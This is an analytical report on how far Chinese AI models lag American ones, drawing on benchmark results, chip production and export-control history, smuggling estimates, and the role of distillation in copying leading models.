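In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that people often spoke of a gap of one or two years, but that the real gap was between originality and imitation. He also said that DeepSeek's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money.

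Liang's stated goal is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, named superintelligence as the ultimate aim. The government's targets are mostly about adoption. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI agents and AI-equipped devices to reach more than 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030, but sets no comparable target for how capable the best model should be. Americans who assume that Beijing is racing for superintelligence because Washington is doing so may be projecting Washington's goals onto Beijing. But a government can pursue both adoption and superintelligence, and one that concentrates on adoption today can change its priorities, as Stalin did after Hiroshima.

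Chinese planners appear to assume that American chip restrictions will last. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that China must rely on itself in AI and master high-end chips and basic software. China has also turned down H200s and pushed its companies towards weaker domestic chips, which it would have less reason to do if it expected the United States to ease the restrictions soon. Nvidia's halt to its licensed shipments in 2026 must have strengthened the case for self-reliance.

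## What tests of AI models show about the gap

Most of the executives who estimated China's lag in 2025 and 2026 gave a number without showing where it came from. Researchers can make better estimates by giving American and Chinese models the same tests, but the results depend on which tests they use. In July 2026, the blogger scaling01 calculated from one set of scores that a new Chinese model was about a month and a half behind the American frontier. Another set put the same model about five months behind.

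### Converting scores into months

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Capabilities Index using *item response theory*, a method from exam research that estimates students' ability and the questions' difficulty together. Because the method accounts for difficulty, it can place two models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

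To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese model available and finds when an American model first scored higher. For example, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, and it scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 153.5. American models therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score about five months before its release.

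From 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models were seven months behind on average, and the lag ranged from four to fourteen months. The longest lag came in the spring of 2024, when China still had no model better than GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

The average lag also depends on how often new Chinese models come out, because the lag grows by a day every day until the next release. If a country releases a model every six months, and each is four months behind when it appears, the lag grows from four months to ten between releases and averages seven.

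Epoch AI's figure for 2026, covering January to late May, is a lag of four months, but it compares open-weight models with closed ones. It is a rough guide to China's position, since most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also used a more lenient rule, which counts an open model as having caught up unless the older closed model is clearly better, given the statistical uncertainty in the scores. If the open model had to score higher, the lag would be six months. The drop from seven months to four is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up. Epoch AI's earlier figure for open models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so that lag has grown slightly.

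### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, runs its own tests of Chinese models. In April 2026, it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five areas: cyber operations, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI committed to the benchmarks in advance and weighted the five areas equally. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

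| Test | Public? | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | Yes | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | Yes | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Fixing software faults (SWE-Bench Verified) | Yes | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | Yes | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | No | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
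| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | Mostly not | 79 | 63 | – | 46 |
| Overall score, in points | | 1260 | 999 | 749 | 800 |

All four models score so high on the mathematics and science tests that those tests barely distinguish them. The other tests can show a larger gap.

CAISI calculates the overall score with a form of item response theory. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, its odds of solving a task are higher by a factor of

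10^(d/400)

GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a task are about 14 times as high. If DeepSeek V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time.

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5 and therefore about eight months behind. DeepSeek had reported results on benchmarks it chose itself, which showed the model on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both only about two months old at the time.

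### Why Stanford called the gap "effectively closed"

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, described the gap between the best American and Chinese models as "effectively closed", according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). In March the best American model was ahead by 2.7%.

That percentage comes from scores of 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a website where people put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. Arena's points use the same formula as CAISI's, but they predict votes instead of solved tasks. A 39-point lead gives odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to 1, so voters should prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

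The 2.7% figure means very little, because the zero point is arbitrary and only the difference between two scores affects the prediction. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the American lead would shrink to 1.6%, and if it subtracted 1,000, the lead would grow to 8.4%, but voters would still prefer the American model 56% of the time.

The 56% is useful to a planner thinking about sales and adoption, because it means the two models are nearly interchangeable for the questions people bring to Arena. But a typical visitor may not ask anything hard enough to separate them, and might not be able to tell which of two long proofs is correct. According to Stanford, American and Chinese models have traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025, but on Epoch AI's index the leading model was American throughout 2023–2025.

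### The sequence in 2026

In June the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In cyber operations, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran separate cyber tests, reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It found that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for those released between January and September 2025. The four-month figure came from 70 tasks that each test a specific skill, and the seven-month figure came from simulated company networks that a model has to break into step by step. AISI warned that open models might not reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that two American models, Claude Mythos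 Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks the company published, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. It came third on the Intelligence Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which gives 58% of its weight to short programming problems and to *agent* tasks, in which a model carries out a series of actions by itself. This is the index scaling01 used to get the lag of a month and a half. The five-month lag came from a preliminary calculation of Kimi K3's score on Epoch AI's index.

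A week later, the two governments' institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). In a simulated attack with 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the leading American models between steps 28 and 29, according to TechInformed.

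Bloomberg Intelligence, Bloomberg's research arm, compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions and puzzles. ChinaTechNews.com (2026) reports in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* that the gap fell from about 15% early in the year to 9% in May and 6% in June. It reached a new low of 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. *DeepSeek新模型V4.1 Flash发力，中美顶尖AI模型跑分差距缩至3%* (凤凰网, 2026) gives the scores behind the 3% as 81.1 and 83.4, and adds that only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

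Expressing the gap as a percentage makes more sense on LiveBench than on Arena, because LiveBench scores run from 0 to 100. But the percentage will always be small when both models score near the top. The Chinese model missed 18.9 points and the other model missed 16.6, so the Chinese model missed 14% more.

Moonshot followed with Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Schock's *Kimi K3.1 Pro rückt Claude Opus 5.5 auf die Pelle* (2026) reported that it scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5. In December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) gave its score as 46 or 47, with the leading closed models 11 to 12 points ahead. The two reports probably used different versions of the index, so they don't show that the gap widened.

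AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that, on three new simulated networks, the Chinese model matched an American frontier model from June. An open-weight model had thus reproduced the jump in cyber ability that AISI had been unsure about in July. AISI judged that the gap had "broadly held".

By late November, the press expected the gap to widen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, cited export controls and a crackdown on distillation in projecting a possible lag of up to nine months, which is not a test result. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to twelve or more if it lost all access to overseas computing.

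Slower releases alone could produce a longer lag. In the earlier example, increasing the time between releases from six months to twelve raises the average lag from seven months to ten, even if each new model is still four months behind when it appears. In practice, other Chinese developers would probably release models in between.

### Converging, steady or diverging?

The table compares each Chinese model with the American models it roughly matched. The lag runs from their release to the Chinese model's release.

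| Chinese model | Measure | Closest American models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (April) | Capabilities Index, Epoch AI | GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | About 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April) | Five areas, CAISI | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Overall score, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June) | Specific cyber skills, AISI | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
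| GLM-5.2 (June) | Simulated networks, AISI | Claude Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Capabilities Index, estimated by scaling01 | GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 (July) | Artificial Analysis index, calculated by scaling01 | – | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (October) | New simulated networks, AISI | Claude Mythos 5 | 4 to 5 months |

On broad or difficult tests, the lag looks steady at roughly four to eight months. The differences between tests are as large as any change over the year. In cyber operations, the lag seems to have narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026 and then stopped narrowing.

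Popular public scoreboards show the gap between Chinese and American models narrowing. LiveBench's percentage gap fell all year, and scaling01's trend lines for the Artificial Analysis index show Chinese models overtaking American ones in late 2027. The same method gives no catch-up date when applied to Epoch AI's index. None of the measured lags shows the gap widening yet.

### Why the measured gap may be wrong

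Developers can train a model on tasks that resemble a well-known benchmark, which may raise its score more than its general ability. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more than makers of closed ones, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks. Z.ai, for instance, placed GLM-5.2's programming ability between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But on PortBench, a private benchmark, CAISI measured 42% for GLM-5.2, well below the older Claude Opus 4.6's score of 60%.

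CAISI's results for DeepSeek V4 Pro seem to fit this suspicion too. The model scored 74% on the public software test and 44% on PortBench, while GPT-5.5 fell only from 81% to 78%. But GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, fell just as far as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which also did badly on the hacking challenges even though they are public. Some of the difference in scores is probably due to some tests being harder.

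Private tests may also be unfair to the follower. CAISI sends its questions to American models through cloud services but runs Chinese models on servers it controls, so in principle only the American companies could have seen the questions. Scores also depend on the instructions a tester gives. Z.ai supplied a special prompt for mathematics, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated open-weight models because it did not tune its set-up for them.

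Most of these comparisons leave out cost. On tasks that both models always solved, Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For the price of one attempt with Claude, a user could make about 44 with DeepSeek. If each DeepSeek attempt had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would succeed 99% of the time. Repeated attempts help only when success is easy to recognise, as it is when breaking into a network, and when the weaker model has some chance of completing the task.

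A model with a low price can still use a lot of computing power. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that the model generated 150 million tokens (short pieces of text) on the index's tests, compared with a median of 87 million. A country short of chips can run fewer copies of a model that needs so much text to reach an answer. scaling01 thinks measured lags understate the real gap partly because they leave out model size and this kind of inefficiency.

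Averages also hide strengths and weaknesses in particular skills. Kimi K3 matched Claude Fable 5 at writing the low-level programs that make AI chips run efficiently, a skill that speeds up AI research. But it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old model, on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics. For a planner worried about cyberattacks, cyber tests are more relevant than an average, and on those Kimi K3 was much further from the frontier than its third place on the Artificial Analysis index suggests.

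Public tests miss models that companies have not released. Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. If American companies regularly hold their models back for six weeks and Chinese companies release theirs at once, a measured lag of five months is really a lag of six and a half. Chinese developers may hold models back too, but nobody outside those companies knows for how long.

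### From the present lag to catch-up time

Tests can establish the calendar lag between released models to within a few months, for the abilities they cover. They cannot establish the catch-up time because they don't measure how much the follower copies or how much compute it has, and in Gan's model the catch-up time depends on both.

Extending the trend lines doesn't solve this problem. scaling01 projected that Chinese models would reach Claude Mythos Preview's overall level between December 2026 and March 2027, about nine to eleven months after that model was announced. In cyber operations, Kimi K3.1 Pro seems to have reached Mythos Preview's level in under seven months. Both the projection and the result come from a period in which American companies kept releasing better models that Chinese developers could learn from.

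A more useful test would measure how long Chinese developers take to match an ability that exists only in unreleased American models. If they took much longer than they do to match a public model, that would suggest that they depend heavily on copying and would slow down if the leader stopped.

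## Chips, compute and the effect of export controls

Chinese models were only months behind American ones in 2026, but Chinese chips were years behind. Most arguments for a lasting American lead therefore start from compute. Chips are much harder to copy than models, and the best ones depend on a handful of companies in the United States and allied countries, whose governments can stop sales. AI also needs more and more chips. According to McGuire, the compute used to train a frontier model has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018.

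### Where China depends on others

Chipmaking relies on *lithography*, which uses light to print circuits on silicon discs called wafers. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Only the Dutch company ASML has ever made EUV machines, according to the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*. The US government has kept them out of China since 2018. Chinese factories use older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines and print a layer several times to get finer detail, which is slower and more expensive.

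Chinese companies are now trying to build both kinds. Li (2026) reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* that they had begun producing advanced DUV machines by July 2026. In September SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, was testing one. But according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), the machine used lenses from the German company Zeiss, which says it sells lithography optics only to ASML.

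EUV is much further off. In October the startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype light source, one component of an EUV machine, and promised to commercialise it in three to five years. Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* puts its output at 15 watts. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that this falls far short of commercial requirements and that experts doubt China can build a viable machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspects such announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless.

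Without EUV, SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, about half the 224 million that Taiwan's TSMC fits with the process it uses for Nvidia's newest chips. Epoch AI expects this gap to last until at least 2030.

SMIC's output also depends on *yield*, the share of chips that work. A larger chip is more likely to contain a defect, so yield falls exponentially with area. In Epoch AI's illustration, a process that yields 70% on a phone chip of 137 square millimetres would yield only 12% on an AI chip of 800. The 70% is an assumption, not a measurement of SMIC's factories. Between 2025 and 2026, Huawei shrank the dies, or pieces of silicon, inside its AI chips from 665 square millimetres to 400, probably to improve yield. Under the same assumption, that change would raise yield from about 18% to 35%.

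Even so, SMIC can probably make enough dies. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated that SMIC could make tens of millions a year if it gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend, Huawei's line of AI chips. Memory is the tighter limit. AI chips need *high-bandwidth memory* (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. China's largest memory maker, CXMT, has only begun to make HBM in quantity. Epoch AI puts Chinese HBM two generations behind, while *Escape Velocity*, from the consultancy Futurum, puts it one generation behind. Huawei has been relying on foreign HBM that Chinese companies stockpiled in 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

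Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It planned to ship a system of 8,192 chips at the end of 2026, while Nvidia's standard rack holds 72. But chips at opposite ends of the Huawei system share connections that can become congested, so performance depends heavily on Huawei's software, which is years behind Nvidia's. When DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips.

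Electricity is the one part of the compute supply chain where China is ahead. Its cheap and plentiful power makes inefficient chips more tolerable, but doesn't make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI expects 1.5 million AI chips from Huawei in 2026. If each drew two kilowatts, including cooling, they would need three gigawatts in total, which is not much for China's grid. The AI Futures Project thinks power would matter more if the decisive period came in the 2030s, when China may have enough chips to use its advantage.

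### Four percent and nine to one

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter controls, says Huawei will produce 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. These widely repeated figures come from McGuire, who multiplied the number of chips each company would make by the performance in its published plans. They are from his generous case, in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and its computing power is under 3% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

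The generous case proved more accurate for 2025. McGuire called 800,000 Huawei chips a "very aggressive" assumption, but the research firm IDC later counted about 812,000, according to Tom's Hardware. Many of them contained foreign parts, so the count is weaker evidence of what Chinese factories can make than it seems.

Epoch AI made a rival estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could supply with memory. Its median for 2026 is 1.5 million:

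| Memory | Huawei chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

Together these chips would equal 880,000 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Nvidia's output would equal 23 million, which makes Huawei's output 3.8% of Nvidia's, or 6% at most. This is close to McGuire's 4%, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if both estimates didn't rely on the two companies' published specifications. Epoch AI calls its smuggling figures highly speculative.

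The estimates differ more about the trend. McGuire expects Huawei to fall further behind. Epoch AI calculates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make about 0.5% of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 and 1% in 2028. So Huawei's total output, as a share of Nvidia's, may fall as the foreign HBM runs out, while the part made with Chinese HBM grows. Even if China's HBM production were 18 times as high at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, Huawei's output in 2030 would be only 12–18% of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

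Nvidia disagrees with such estimates. A spokesperson told The Wire China that China's ability to produce competitive AI systems at scale "is a fact". Nvidia wants to sell to China, and its case for doing so is stronger if Huawei is a strong competitor.

The gap between the two countries is smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, so none of these percentages measures it. Huawei made only about half of the 1.65 million AI chips that Chinese companies delivered in 2025, and China bought an estimated 2.2 million Nvidia chips that year. These outweigh the chips that Google and Amazon design, which add to the American total. Lennart Heim estimated the national gap at roughly ten to one in *Chinese AI Will Match America's* in 2025, and Parrack put it at about nine to one in October 2026.

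| Estimate | What it compares | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips in each country, 2024 | 5 to 1 |
| Heim | Total compute, 2025 | About 10 to 1 |
| Parrack | Total AI compute, 2026 | About 9 to 1 |
| Study cited by Anthropic | Available compute if the US tightens its controls | About 11 to 1 |
| Institute for Progress | New compute in 2026 without exports or smuggling | 21–49 to 1 |
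| Epoch AI | Nvidia's and Huawei's output, 2026 | About 25 to 1 |

The first three rows describe the chips each country has, including those bought in earlier years. Production figures show where the ratio between the two countries is heading if China can't import chips. A planner who quotes 25 to 1 as the present balance overstates the American advantage almost threefold.

### Pooling

The best model comes from one project, so China could reduce its disadvantage by putting most of its chips into a single project. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China has 15% of the world's advanced compute and gives two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world total, to a national project. The leading American company has 15–20%. The United States therefore has five times as much compute as China, but its largest project has only 1.5 to 2 times as much as China's.

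Parrack's higher ratio makes little difference to this. If one American laboratory had a fifth of American compute, it would have 1.8 times as much as all of China. But to pool its compute, China would have to take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers, and the United States could pool its compute too. In October 2026 Parrack still treated Chinese pooling as hypothetical.

Heim thinks export controls affect a country's whole economy more than its best AI model. A manufacturer with one production line can still make an excellent product, but can't make many or test many new designs. Similarly, a Chinese company may train a model close to the frontier and then lack the chips to run it for everyone who wants it. By Parrack's ratio, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China even if their models were equally good.

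### Tightening, loosening and smuggling

American policy has changed direction several times since 2022.

| Date | Event | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | The US bans sales to China of chips as capable as Nvidia's A100. Nvidia designs the A800 and H800 to stay within the limits | Tightening |
| 2023–24 | TSMC makes nearly three million dies for Huawei, which orders them through a front company | Evasion |
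| October 2023 | The US bans the H800 | Tightening |
| December 2024 | The US restricts HBM, five months after the plan leaked and Chinese companies could start stockpiling | Tightening |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Tightening |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that rule | Loosening |
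| December 2025 | Trump approves H200 sales | Loosening |
| By May 2026 | Prosecutors charge a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion of servers to China | Enforcement |
| November 2026 | The US restricts remote access to chips abroad | Tightening |

Until November 2026 the controls covered selling chips but not renting them. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly trained their best models on restricted chips in Southeast Asian data centres. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the new rule closes this route by requiring exporters to get a licence if they know that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce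 Department sees a high risk of diversion, according to CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have until February 2027 to get a licence, so the rule can hardly have affected any model released in 2026. The rule came while a senior Commerce official was pressing staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

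Smuggling seems to have grown a lot. Heim wrote in 2025 that estimates were typically in the tens of thousands of chips. By December 2026, SemiAnalysis counted restricted Nvidia chips totaling more than 1.5 gigawatts in China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, that would be 750,000 to a million chips.

### China without the controls

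The effect of the export controls depends on how much compute China would have had without them. In 2025, the AI Futures Project tentatively estimated that the controls made compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, so a given budget would buy 62% as much. Chinese companies were also spending only a quarter as much as American ones on AI chips. On these figures, American companies were adding 6.4 times as much compute as Chinese ones, and would still have added about four times as much if the controls had been lifted.

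That calculation assumes that Chinese companies would have spent the same amount without the controls. McGuire thinks they spend little mainly because they can't buy the chips. Before the controls, China supplied 20–25% of Nvidia's revenue. If it still bought a fifth of the computing power Nvidia sells, it would receive the equivalent of 4.6 million H100s in 2026, about five times Huawei's expected output. So the effect of the controls could be modest or enormous, depending on why Chinese companies spend so little.

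Low sales of Nvidia's H200 to Chinese companies after the H200 decision don't show whether a lack of chips was holding back their spending, because Beijing discouraged the purchases. Without that pressure, companies short of chips should have bought as many H200s as Nvidia would sell them. Their executives do complain about the lack of chips. According to Anthropic, one at a large Chinese cloud company called the effect of access to restricted American chips "huge, really huge".

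Four years of export controls also provide evidence against both assumptions about catching up. If China could replace American chips quickly, the chip gap should have narrowed by now, but it hasn't. Epoch AI puts Huawei three to four years behind and expects that to continue until at least 2030. Chinese models should have fallen further behind if compute guaranteed a growing lead, but as of late 2026 they hadn't. The second finding is weaker evidence, because smuggled and rented chips meant that Chinese developers never had to do without American hardware.

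### DeepSeek's R1

The best-known argument about the controls concerns R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek had reported spending only about $6 million to train V3, the model R1 was built on, and Nvidia's share price fell by about 17% after R1's release. If a Chinese company could match OpenAI's o1 this cheaply with inferior chips, the controls seemed to have failed.

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that V3's low cost was in line with the existing trend. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given ability was falling about fourfold a year, so American models from about a year earlier should have become three to four times cheaper to match. V3 was also somewhat worse than those models, which he thought accounted for another factor of two, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. He said that Anthropic's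 Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. If that means $40 million, V3 was about seven times cheaper.

The $6 million also covered only one training run, not the research behind it. DeepSeek reportedly owned 50,000 Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American developer. Some were H800s, probably bought before the 2023 ban, and others were H20s, which were still legal. R1 therefore shows little about what China could do without American chips.

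Amodei's explanation for R1 was that training models to reason was new, and companies were still spending so little on it that an extra million dollars brought large gains. Several companies could therefore reach the same level for a while. He expected this to end soon as spending grew.

Later events support Amodei's explanation of DeepSeek's success more than they support his forecast. The failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei's chips suggests that DeepSeek depended on Nvidia, but by late 2026 tests still showed no sign that Chinese models were falling further behind. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and has long campaigned for controls, but R1 remains poor evidence that chips don't matter. There is much better evidence that chips are getting past the controls. Amodei thought that a million chips might be physically difficult to smuggle, and SemiAnalysis's figure suggests that smugglers have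 come close to that number.

The cost curve also helps to explain how China can have so much less compute and yet be only months behind. If training compute grows 4.2-fold a year and each unit of it becomes four times as effective, the two together grow about 17-fold. A developer with 3.5 times less compute than the leader, which is Parrack's estimate for a Chinese laboratory, is then about five months behind:

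ln 3.5 / ln 17 ≈ 0.44 years

This assumes that the follower's compute grows as fast as the leader's and that both get new methods at the same time. If the follower's compute stopped growing, the follower would improve only through better methods and would need 11 months to reach the leader's present level. A year later, it would need another 23 months to reach the level the leader had by then. How fast China's compute grows therefore matters more to a planner than how much it has now.

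### Do controls make China self-sufficient sooner?

David Sacks and others worry that the controls will eventually help Huawei by giving it a protected market. The worry has some basis. Nvidia had 66% of China's AI chip market in 2024, and Bernstein analysts expected its share to fall to about 8% in the coming years, according to Tom's Hardware. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips find faults that the company can fix. Huawei is also paying for domestic lithography and persuading factories to try unproven machines, which the factories have less reason to do when they can buy from ASML.

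But market share is a bad measure of self-sufficiency. Chinese companies sold 1.65 million chips in their home market in 2025, a 41% share. If Nvidia had sold nothing there, the same number of Chinese chips would have been more than 90% of the market, and China would have had less compute. Anthropic points out that Beijing's big chip programmes began years before the controls. The longest-running restriction has so far produced no substitute. Eight years after losing access to ASML's EUV machines, China still has no viable one of its own.

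A ban on Nvidia's chips gives Huawei customers, but a ban on the lithography machines used to make chips makes it harder for Huawei to supply those customers. The AI Futures Project expects China to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, but not until the late 2030s if the United States enforces the controls strictly and extends them to key equipment and components.

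Export controls can also cause a shortage now and more domestic production later. Suppose controls halve China's supply of AI chips until 2034 but make China self-sufficient in that year instead of 2040. They would help a plan that depends on an American lead until 2030, but may not help one that depends on a lead until 2040, because for the last six years China would no longer need any chips that Washington could withhold.

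One could separate these effects by comparing products that the United States restricted with similar ones that it did not. Total Chinese chip production is not enough, because it would probably have grown anyway. If the controls drive Chinese investment, spending and quality should rise faster in the restricted products, starting soon after each restriction. HBM is a good candidate for this test because the controls on it began in December 2024. SemiAnalysis expected CXMT to go from 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026. That fits the argument, but the AI boom has made HBM more profitable for every producer, so one would need to know how fast CXMT would have expanded without the controls.

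American export controls mostly don't cover the machines that bond stacked chips together. Chinese customers have bought many more of these machines from abroad. China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. Yet the Chinese toolmaker Naura presented its own version in March 2026. China is evidently building substitutes even for machines it can still import, perhaps because it expects to lose access to them.

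China's reluctance to buy H200s supports the same conclusion. McGuire thought its earlier refusal of the weaker H20 was almost certainly a bargaining tactic. If so, Chinese companies should buy freely once Beijing gets what it wants. If they keep moving to domestic chips while they can legally buy better American ones, the push for self-sufficiency no longer depends on the controls. In that case, lifting the controls would not win back the market that Sacks hoped to keep.

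## Copying from the leader

A Chinese developer short of chips can still benefit from computing an American company has already done. Finding out how to train a better model takes a great deal of compute, and a rival that copies the result doesn't have to repeat the search. This may help explain why Chinese models are only months behind when Chinese chips are years behind. Copying also matters for forecasts, because a follower can copy only what the leader has already made.

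### What each route transfers

Copying can mean anything from reading a published paper to stealing a model's *weights*, the trained numbers that determine how it behaves.

| Route | What the follower gets | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Published research | Ideas and methods that someone else has tested | The skill to reproduce them and the compute to train a model |
| Open-weight models | A finished model to run, study and modify | Chips to run it, and usually the data and methods behind it |
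| Staff who change employers | Unwritten skill, including knowledge of what failed | Compute and a capable team |
| Distillation | Some of a stronger model's abilities, as examples to train on | A good model of its own to train |
| Use of the leader's models as research tools | Labour, such as writing code for experiments | Compute and ideas worth testing |
| Theft of methods | Unpublished research results | Compute and the skill to apply them |
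| Theft of weights | The leader's whole model at its present level | Chips to run it and the knowledge to build the next one |

Publishing research and releasing models are legal, and American developers can also study Chinese open-weight models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS, a major AI conference, in which 41% worked in China and 34% in the United States. Chinese companies evidently have many researchers who can develop their own methods.

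### How distillation works

To distil a model, a developer gives it many tasks, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the original technique, the second model learned to match the probabilities that the first one gave to each possible next word. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that companies that sell access to their models don't reveal those probabilities, so a rival can train only on the text.

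The most useful text for copying a model is often the reasoning it writes before it answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment with a small open-weight model, Llama-3.2-3B. On school mathematics problems, it scored 3% after training on questions and answers alone, and 52–55% after training on the reasoning of three American models. On a harder mathematics test, it scored 11% with answers alone and only 12–16% with reasoning. The model may have been too small to learn more.

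Anthropic ran a similar test on programming. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026) reports that a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of the reasoning. This 8.6-point difference is slightly larger than the seven points between GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro when the US government ran the same benchmark.

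### The accusations and the replies

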